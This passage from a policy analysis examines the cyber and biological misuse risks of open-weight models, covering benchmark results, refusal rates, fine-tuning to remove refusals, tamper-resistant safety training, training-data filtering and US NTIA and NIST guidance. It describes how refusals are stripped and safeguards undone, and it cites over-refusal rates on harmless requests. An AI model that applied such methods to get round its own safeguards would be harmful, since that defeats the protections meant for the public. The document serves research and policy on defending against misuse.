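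Open-weight developers might have taken much longer than usual to catch up with Mythos Preview, but Z.ai apparently needed only a few months. In June, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on CAISI's version of ExploitBench. Two months later, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, then trained it for longer and in more varied ways. Defences planned around Kimi K3's results in July would have been out of date by the end of August. A lag of the same number of months can also mean a larger difference in ability when closed models are improving faster.

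### What the tests leave out

The test network "The Last Ones" has no defensive software and no security staff trying to stop the intruder. A model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. A real company's network may have no such route, and its staff may notice the intruder early. The results therefore probably overstate how often an attack on a well-run organisation would succeed. They may be more realistic for the many small organisations that don't monitor their networks.

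Other choices make the open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of each model, which a determined attacker would do. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. There are also few benchmarks. Kimi K3's overall score is based on ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all concern a single piece of software. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on that benchmark in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in the joint assessment, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

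How the tests treated closed models matters more for marginal risk. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models to see the most they could do, which is the right way to measure how far apart the developers are. But an attacker who signs up for Claude or ChatGPT gets the filtered version, and cannot sign up for Mythos Preview at all. Comparing unfiltered models therefore understates what an open-weight release adds for attackers who would otherwise have only safeguarded closed models. GLM-5.3 can be four months behind and still be the most capable hacking model that an unvetted person can use freely.

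That advantage shrinks if the closed models' safeguards fail, and Fasano and colleagues tried only simple techniques for getting around them. GLM-5.3 was still a large step compared with earlier open-weight models. The Japanese institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing exploit code.

### Skill and computing power

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues that a model is only part of a threat. A skilled security team with enormous computing resources had been using Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced what it could do. Webster points out that someone who downloads a model needs their own expertise and computing power to get similar results, and that hardware to run the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. He wonders whether any attackers have the skill,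 resources and motive, and lack only a better open-weight model.

The argument is weaker on computing power. An attacker can rent hardware by the hour and doesn't need the capacity to serve many users at once. AISI's runs on the simulated network cost at most $85 each. Kimi K3 needed ten attempts for one complete success, which at that price would cost $850, probably less than 20 hours of a human expert's time. Those are hosted-service prices. Running a private copy on rented machines could cost considerably more, but hardly enough to deter a criminal group. Computing power does limit attackers who want to search large amounts of software for unknown flaws, as Anthropic's team did, because such a search may take thousands of runs.

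Webster's argument about skill is stronger. In every test described here, professionals chose the target, prepared the tools and started the model. On "The Last Ones" they also gave it access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. None of the tests measured uplift, the increase in what a person can do with the model's help. Measuring uplift would require a controlled trial with beginners, who might fail for reasons that an expert tester never encounters.

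Highly skilled attackers may also gain relatively little, because they can already do much of the work themselves. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers can already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos find, without using such models. The same is presumably true of a state's hackers, though a model might let them attack more targets at once. Criminals with some experience, who can get into a network but would struggle to take control of it, probably have the most to gain. A model that completes the later steps by itself supplies the skill they lack. As models manage longer attacks unaided, Webster's point about skill will apply to fewer people.

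### Recorded attacks

Few public reports connect an attack with an open-weight model. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This is the closest thing to a documented case, but an agent is a program that directs a model, and these open-source agents may have directed a closed one.

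No serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point in his newsletter and thought it weakened the case for banning open models, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the company Donweb. The absence of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied that criminals would use such a model almost immediately.

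A lack of public reports of attacks with open-weight models would be only limited evidence that such attacks are rare, because they are hard to detect. No developer can monitor a private copy of a model, and the victim sees only the intrusion, which may look the same whether a person or a model carried it out. Investigators can sometimes recover an attacker's own files, but that can take many months. The public record will therefore tend to undercount attacks with open-weight models relative to closed ones, even if attackers use both equally.

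## Can chemical and biological misuse be prevented once weights are public?

Public evidence on chemical and biological misuse of open-weight models is much more limited than the evidence on hacking, because testers can't run an experiment in which a model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Most of it shows how often a model answers dangerous questions rather than whether the answers would help anyone. Still, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological or chemical attack as a credible possibility.

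### What testers have measured

The broadest public comparison is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. It tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions written by expert biologists. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when a member of the public asks them, because they concern matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous topics.

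| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July 2026) | Closed | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | Closed | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | Under 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, answered most of the dangerous questions but also refused slightly more of the harmless ones than most models did.

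Keeping weights secret does not by itself make a model cautious. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of the dangerous questions. But Google could change the behaviour of a model it hosted. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% as Google's service began to block such questions itself.

One permissive model can also undo much of the protection provided by other models' refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strict closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available, and estimates that closed models lead by only about four months. However, that lead is in general capability, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model. BioTIER also counts any substantive answer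 as a failure to refuse, even if it is wrong.

A newer American open-weight model, Beam, did better, scoring 64.6% on BioTIER according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company rates Beam's biological and chemical risks as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating therefore covers only the risk Beam adds, relative to a baseline that changes as similar models are released.

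Official testing of open-weight models in biology is very limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 focused mainly on hacking, as did UK AISI's analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

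Evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner. BioTIER does not yet cover them, although SecureBio plans to add chemical, radiological and nuclear topics, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 left them out. Outsiders often have only the developer's own rating, such as Reflection AI's. Some information is withheld deliberately, since a detailed account of what a model gets right could help an attacker. SecureBio gives its questions only to developers and vetted researchers, and it hides the name of one topic on which most of the 52 models answered every question.

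### OpenAI's worst-case test

A refusal rate describes a model as its developer released it, but an attacker can alter the model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the most dangerous version they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, who could train a published model further but could not build such a model from scratch.

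The team used reinforcement learning to remove refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and a scoring system rewards the ones the trainer wants, in this case answers that complied with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. For another version, the team added training on biology problems and on using a web browser.

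They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to simulate what an attacker could get from it after bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

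The biology-trained gpt-oss scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology benchmarks except one, where it led by one point. The two scored about the same in separate tests with SecureBio. The biology-trained model was generally slightly better than other open-weight models. In SecureBio's tests, it led DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points when both had a browser. The biology-trained gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what models could do, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

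The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so it probably understated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But the test may also have understated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests offered a partial check.

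The study's baseline quickly became outdated. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0% on a test of practical virology problems, higher than every human expert who had taken it. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, so it would no longer be reassuring to find that an open-weight model is no better than OpenAI's best closed model.

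Open-weight models have also improved. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. On SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.2 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did not refuse. If GLM-5.2 is as strong in biology as it is overall, an attacker who removed its refusals could have a model well above the level that OpenAI found acceptable for gpt-oss. This is an inference, because CAISI's overall score includes science questions but no test of help with weapons. No comparable worst-case study of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 in biology appears to be public.

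Closed models' lead over open-weight models may also be growing more slowly in biology than in hacking. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological capability. That gives open-weight developers a chance to catch up, unless the tests have become too easy to show further progress.

Wallace and colleagues expected something like this. They warned that a series of releases could move open-weight models past the High level even if each added little, and that even small models might reach it. Developers would then need safeguards that still work after an attacker changes the weights.

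### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is the most common safeguard built into a model's weights. According to Reflection AI's account of Beam, a model first received the company's safety policy along with a request and wrote several possible answers, each with its reasoning. Another model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The developers then trained Beam on the remaining examples with the policy removed, so that it had to reason about safety without seeing the rules. After that, they used reinforcement learning to reward Beam for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

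Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the examples in one stage of training and 5% of the tasks in another. Both figures are for a separate safety model whose behaviour the developers later merged into Beam. The larger drawback for legitimate users is that models also fail to comply with some harmless requests. Across all types of harm, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning improved refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms while reducing compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, and the merging stage then reversed much of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model in BioTIER, answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, though most of its mistakes were on questions close to dangerous topics.

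Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against anyone willing to alter the model. OpenAI's team removed refusals from gpt-oss with only light adjustment of the training settings. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, so an attacker may not need any skill in machine learning. Refusal training mainly stops people who use the original model and give up after a refusal.

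Developers of closed models back up the models' refusals with other safeguards. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate filters off, an early version rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. With the filters on, every version refused. OpenAI then corrected the model itself before release. A private copy of an open-weight model would have had only its own refusals as protection.

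### Making the training harder to undo

Several research groups have tried to make safety training resist further fine-tuning. One method, circuit breaking, changes the intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it processes text. Researchers train the model on examples of harmless and dangerous text so that these numbers stay the same for the harmless examples but become scrambled for the dangerous ones. Another method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the intermediate numbers to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

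These methods add a training stage to a finished model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. Some have serious side effects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left out one well-known technique because it was expensive and delicate, and had damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities in earlier tests.

O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Harmless fine-tuning can also undo them. When the team further trained models protected by circuit breaking on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly wore off. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could accidentally remove the safeguard.

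The likely reason is that safety training on a finished model rarely removes the information it has already learned. It makes only a shallow change to the model's behaviour, which further training gradually undoes.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

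Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list of biological terms. A small AI classifier could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. For most of the training data, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents. In the final phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

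To measure the effect, the team used questions about biology that relates to weapons but is harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on standard tests of general ability did not suffer.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood, and the models showed substantial resistance throughout. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

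An attack of ten thousand steps is still modest. It took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which someone could rent for perhaps $100. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could spend thousands of times as much. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many thousands, and they think good training data may be harder to get. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent would need experts willing to help.

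A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered models did well when given the relevant summary, so a filtered model with a search engine could recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, which suggests the two safeguards work better together. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information defeated every defence the team tried.

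O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may be able to download a technical paper without understanding it, and a model that can explain the paper, connect it with others and answer questions still adds something. The same weakness also helps legitimate users, because a vaccine researcher can give a filtered model the papers that were left out of its training data.

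Weak filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. A model can presumably learn a fact from half as many documents. O'Brien and colleagues deleted nearly everything they could find on the subject, but their models were far smaller and weaker than gpt-oss. It is unknown whether thorough filtering works as well on a model the size of GLM-5.3.

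Developers have been slow to filter hazardous material out of training data. Beam's filtering removed duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and Reflection AI leaves filters for individual harms to future models. A developer has to decide on filtering before the expensive part of training begins, and fixing a filter that is too weak could mean training the model again.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cyber

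O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but fails for general tendencies. Knowledge of how a particular virus behaves comes from a small set of specialised documents, and if these are removed, a model's general intelligence cannot easily make up for the loss. A model needs no such knowledge to produce abusive text, and other researchers found that filtering out toxic material sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

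Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read code, find a bug and test a fix has most of the skills it needs to exploit the bug. Wallace and colleagues saw this when they trained gpt-oss on hacking problems and its scores barely improved. Most of its remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon, and a developer would want to fix those for every customer. Removing enough material to make a model bad at hacking would probably also make it bad at programming, one of the main abilities developers sell.

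During a cyberattack, the model can also get much of the information it needs by reading the target software. A filtered model would therefore be in the same position as one that had just been given the relevant biology paper.

Vaccine research and biological weapons work share many laboratory methods, and BioTIER classifies 149 of its questions as ones verified scientists should be able to ask. A filter strict enough to remove that material would make the model less useful to those scientists. Chemistry probably falls somewhere in between, since industry uses many of the same reactions and ingredients as weapon-makers, but public tests of filtering for chemistry are hard to find.

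### Specialised biological models

Some open-weight models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences, and ESM3 predicts and designs proteins. In December 2025, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein-design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Scientists use such models to develop medicines, but the worry is that someone could also use them to design a more harmful toxin or virus.

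A model that completes DNA sequences does not hold a conversation, so training it to refuse makes little sense. Developers instead rely mostly on filtering, which means leaving the sequences of dangerous pathogens out of the training data. Filtering seems to work less well here than it did for O'Brien and colleagues. Scale, an AI company working with SecureBio and several universities, reports that harmful knowledge may persist inside such models after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. This may be because related organisms share much of their biology, so a model can infer some of what it was not shown.

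Open biological models used to require specialist skills, which limited who could misuse them, but general-purpose AI agents are reducing the need for those skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that agents can help people remove the models' safeguards and help experts test many more designs. RAND, an American research institute, has built tests of whether agents can choose the right biological tool and carry out simple tasks with it. In SecureBio's tests, an early version of GPT-5.5 understood such tools well but often refused to use them for worrying purposes. An open-weight agent with its refusals removed would not provide that protection.

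Rules for general-purpose models mostly don't cover these tools, and rules based on size alone tend to miss the small ones. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which a model limited to DNA or proteins probably cannot do. If so, the Act's duties to make safeguards robust would not apply to such a model, however dangerous it was in its own field. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 computing operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

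### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

Even a model with no safeguards can only give advice. Someone still has to grow the organism or make the chemical, and experts disagree about how much of the difficulty is in that work. NTI sees a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can calculate and what a laboratory can carry out. If NTI is right, releasing weights adds less risk than the question-and-answer tests suggest.

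The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues describe, in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology with or without help from mid-2025 language models. The models produced no statistically significant overall benefit. However, so many people in both groups failed to complete the whole procedure that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models showed signs of helping with individual steps.

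SecureBio's researchers put more weight on the advice models can give. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style tests overlook troubleshooting, which means finding out why an experiment has failed. Experts usually acquire that skill through years of practice, and models now do very well on written tests of it. The summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, adds that the team has confirmed in real laboratories that AI-written procedures work. This shows that the instructions can be sound, but not that a beginner could follow them.

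The two sides are partly talking about different people. A novice may not notice that a culture is contaminated, or may describe the problem so badly that even an excellent model gives the wrong advice. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and may lack only knowledge of a particular pathogen. SecureBio's experts thought that GPT-5.5 would be of limited help to novices because it gives only general guidance on dangerous topics, but that it could still point experienced people in the right direction. An open-weight model without refusals could also give both groups the details. The trial's result is reassuring about novices, who far outnumber trained biologists, but it provides little evidence about the biologists, who are more capable.

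The trial is also a poor guide to current open-weight models. If these are about four months behind closed models, they probably matched the models in the trial by the end of 2025. A repeat with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would be more informative, but such trials are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what researchers can ask people to make. Automation may also weaken the barrier eventually. GovAI expects that machines could one day do more of the laboratory work.

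Checks on orders for synthetic DNA are useful whichever side is right, and a government can strengthen them after a model's weights are public. They cannot catch every dangerous order, and some models can already help design orders to evade them. NTI reports that the United States now has its first serious bipartisan bill to make the checks compulsory.

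## What do US agencies ask of developers who release weights?

Few safeguards still work after a model's weights are published, so most of what a government can ask of the developer has to happen before release. The main US federal guidance on this is voluntary and comes from two documents that agencies prepared under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. NTIA advised the president on open-weight policy, and NIST advised developers on how to manage misuse.

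### NTIA's report

The order told the Department of Commerce to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, then report to the president on the models' risks and benefits and recommend a policy. NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events and published its findings in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential or specially selected data, or if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. Open weights could add to that risk because people who couldn't jailbreak a closed model could use an open one, and could share altered versions and instructions for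 misuse without the developer's knowledge. NTIA wanted researchers to study each of the four kinds of weapon separately. It also wanted the government to consider biological design tools of any size, although the order's definition covered only models with tens of billions of parameters.

NTIA expected that, in the near term, open models would help hackers most with phishing and similar deception. Attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit, a kit for exploiting known flaws, and might not switch to open models. Defenders could also benefit, by adapting open models to their own sensitive data without sending it to another company. NTIA called the marginal risk uncertain. That was reasonable in mid-2024, but Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which goes well beyond phishing.

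NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. Restricting weights might keep dangerous models from amateurs and hostile states. But it would hamper safety research, could drive investment abroad and would achieve little if other countries kept releasing them. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found it does for open-source software. Accepting openness would burden developers least but would leave the government less able to understand new risks or respond to them.

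NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time and could not show that they would never be justified. Models were changing too fast to extrapolate from current ones, and most research covered models that were already public. A ban would also have made the missing evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers learn about these models by working with them. NTIA therefore recommended monitoring. This was a sensible response to weak evidence only if the monitoring took place, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to track and respond to many of the risks.

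### Collect, evaluate, act

The monitoring plan was a repeating cycle:

1. Collect evidence. The government would encourage audits of leading models, and require them where it had the authority. These would include closed models, because open-weight models tend to gain the same abilities later. It would also decide which models needed testing before their developers released the weights, and choose indicators and thresholds for each risk.
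2. Evaluate it. Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.
3. Act if necessary. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could restrict access to models or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials.

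NTIA illustrated the plan with the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training someone still needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and where that person could get the materials. They would then look up the options:

| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
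| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, lightly regulated | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to certain kinds of closed models. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on services that let customers train closed models, for example on biological data.

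NTIA included the table to show how a decision might work, not as proposed policy. In it, NTIA never suggests restricting models when only people with doctorates gain the ability to make a weapon. NTIA treated the risk of sophisticated scientists creating more potent weapons separately, so officials would need another table for the trained biologists who may gain most from a model without refusals.

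NTIA expected open models to match closed ones within "months or years". For hacking, 2026 estimates put the gap at the short end of that range, roughly four to seven months. NTIA took nine months to produce its report, so an agency that began work only when a closed model crossed a threshold would probably finish after an open-weight model had crossed it too.

Six months after the report came out, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned it. Since then, no agency appears to have adopted the full cycle, which includes maintaining a list of risks, indicators and thresholds. CAISI does part of it by measuring how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, which is what the runway refers to. But the government does not seem to have said what result would lead it to act.

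### NIST's two drafts

A different part of the order called for guidelines for developers. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, wrote two drafts of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024, 2025). The first came out on 26 July 2024, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The revised draft followed in January 2025 and is more than twice as long.

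Both drafts have seven objectives, with suggested practices under each. In the January draft, they amount to the following steps for a developer:

1. Identify the risk. Before training, forecast the model's abilities from similar models already in use. Describe who might misuse it and how, then estimate how likely each kind of misuse is and how much harm it would do.
2. Plan. Match each worrying ability with safeguards, and allow enough time and money for them.
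3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. For a model that the developer intends to publish, this matters mainly until the release date.
4. Measure the risk. Test the model's abilities and have a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to get past the safeguards.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment. Add safeguards, assess the risk that remains, and consider changing or delaying the release if that risk is too high.
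6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Testing and the release decision matter most for open weights. NIST recommends fine-tuning the model to find its maximum capabilities, and considering attackers who have its parameters. A developer who followed this advice would run a test similar to OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the most risk the developer will tolerate, because attackers keep learning after release. The developer of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards if the margin proves too small, but the margin for published weights has to last for as long as anyone finds the model useful.

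In July, NIST advised developers to widen access to a model, for example by releasing its weights, only once they had adequately managed the risk of misuse. It warned that releasing weights limits a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. But it also said developers should weigh any limits on access to weights against the benefits of openness, including for safety research.

In January, NIST added staged release to its list of safeguards. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, study how people use it, and publish the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in this order but planned to wait no more than 11 days before publishing the weights. That is long enough to catch an obvious problem, but probably too short to catch a careful attacker.

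NIST makes fewer recommendations for the period after developers release the weights, and none of them affects copies on private machines. In its July draft, NIST recommended that developers find other ways to detect misuse and use what they learn to guide future releases. In January, it added that developers should keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms to deal with versions that people distribute for harmful purposes. It also advised the platforms to adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and to monitor for violations.

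### What changed between the drafts

Several of the January changes gave developers more freedom:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the document | "Guidelines" | "Voluntary guidelines" |
| Marginal risk | Part of estimating the impact of each threat | Defines the scope of the whole document |
| Limits on risk | Developer sets a threshold for each threat | Developer matches abilities with safeguards and considers its own risk tolerance |
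| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| Other organisations | Briefly mentioned | Suggestions for eight groups, including hosting platforms |
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | General examples | Two detailed appendices |

In both drafts, NIST told developers to compare their model with the tools attackers already have, but in January it limited the whole document to the risk a model adds. This change matters especially for open weights, because a released model becomes one of those existing tools. Since NIST set no fixed date for the comparison, a series of releases could each add a little risk and pass, even as the total grows.

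NIST's January draft also dropped the July draft's advice to set a threshold for each threat. The July draft was not strict, since developers would have chosen the thresholds themselves, but a developer following it would have written down in advance what it considered unacceptable. Outsiders could then have compared that with what the developer released. Under the January draft, a developer could follow every practice and still release a very capable model if it judged the remaining risk tolerable.

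### The chemical and biological appendix

In the appendices to its January draft, NIST suggests that developers assessing chemical and biological misuse consider attackers with different resources, from a lone person with little expertise to an organised group or a state. It then suggests they ask which barriers the model lowers. These can be technical, such as working out why an experiment failed, operational, such as getting equipment, or motivational. For example, a person who thought a weapon was too difficult to make might try after a model made the process look manageable.

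NIST considers trials with people more reliable than tests of a model's answers. It wants these trials to be large enough to rule out a worrying effect. The virology trial with novices described earlier was too small to do that. NIST also recommends examining the most successful participants closely, because a few of them could pose a serious risk even if the average participant improved only slightly.

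The appendix is less helpful on safeguards for open weights. The four that NIST highlights are safer training, blocking attempted misuse, limiting access, and working with suppliers such as DNA synthesis companies. Blocking misuse and limiting access both depend largely on hosting the model. In NIST's example of tiered access, anyone who passes a basic identity check could get help with scientific literature, while laboratory assistance might require proof that the user works for a suitable institution. Help with spreading a dangerous agent would be highly restricted.

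A developer can't apply such tiers to a file that anyone can download. It has to remove the most dangerous abilities from the model or accept that anyone who downloads it will have them. NIST notes that filtering the training data may fail if an attacker steals the weights and trains the model on the missing material. That passage does not discuss published weights, but an attacker could do the same with them.

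### The cyber appendix

NIST describes three ways a model could increase harm from hacking. The model could automate work so that each attacker attempts more attacks, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or let more people attempt attacks. A developer can start from the harm that a type of attack already causes and estimate how much the model would increase it.

In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then carry out the same operation in 80% of the time:

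new number of attacks = old number ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1.25 × old number

If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is 25% of the baseline. For a type of attack that costs its victims a hypothetical $1 billion a year, the model would add $250 million. NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The extra targets might be harder to break into, which would reduce the effect, but cheaper attacks might also attract more attackers.

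NIST warns that developers may be unable to make a model refuse every malicious hacking request without also blocking some legitimate work, because the two can look alike. It still thinks making models less helpful with openly malicious tasks may be an important part of managing the risk, alongside other safeguards. One of these is monitoring accounts over time for suspicious patterns, which only a model's host can do. Another is giving trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Developers of open-weight models can also do this before publishing the weights, but NIST cautions that patching is slow and that many old systems can no longer receive patches.

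### The comments

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July draft. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that supports open AI, argued that the draft was poorly suited to open developers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, made the same argument. Their criticism had some merit, because the objective on model theft matters little once a developer releases the weights, and much of the advice on monitoring assumes that the developer can see what users do.

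The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The January draft is easier for open developers to use than the earlier version because it focuses on marginal risk, staged release and the role of hosting platforms. But NIST could not remove the main difficulty, which arises because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, complained that the July draft treated all dual-use models alike. It also wanted NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST partly addressed these concerns in January by letting developers choose practices they considered appropriate and proportionate. It also conceded in a new footnote that the current state of the science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully.

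Other commenters, including Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI, asked for different changes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, responded to the July draft by asking NIST to arrange the objectives in chronological order, from before a model is trained to after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives but added a diagram linking them to stages of development.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, welcomed the guidance in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It also noted that developers would need future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The January draft still dealt only with deliberate misuse.

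### An unfinished document

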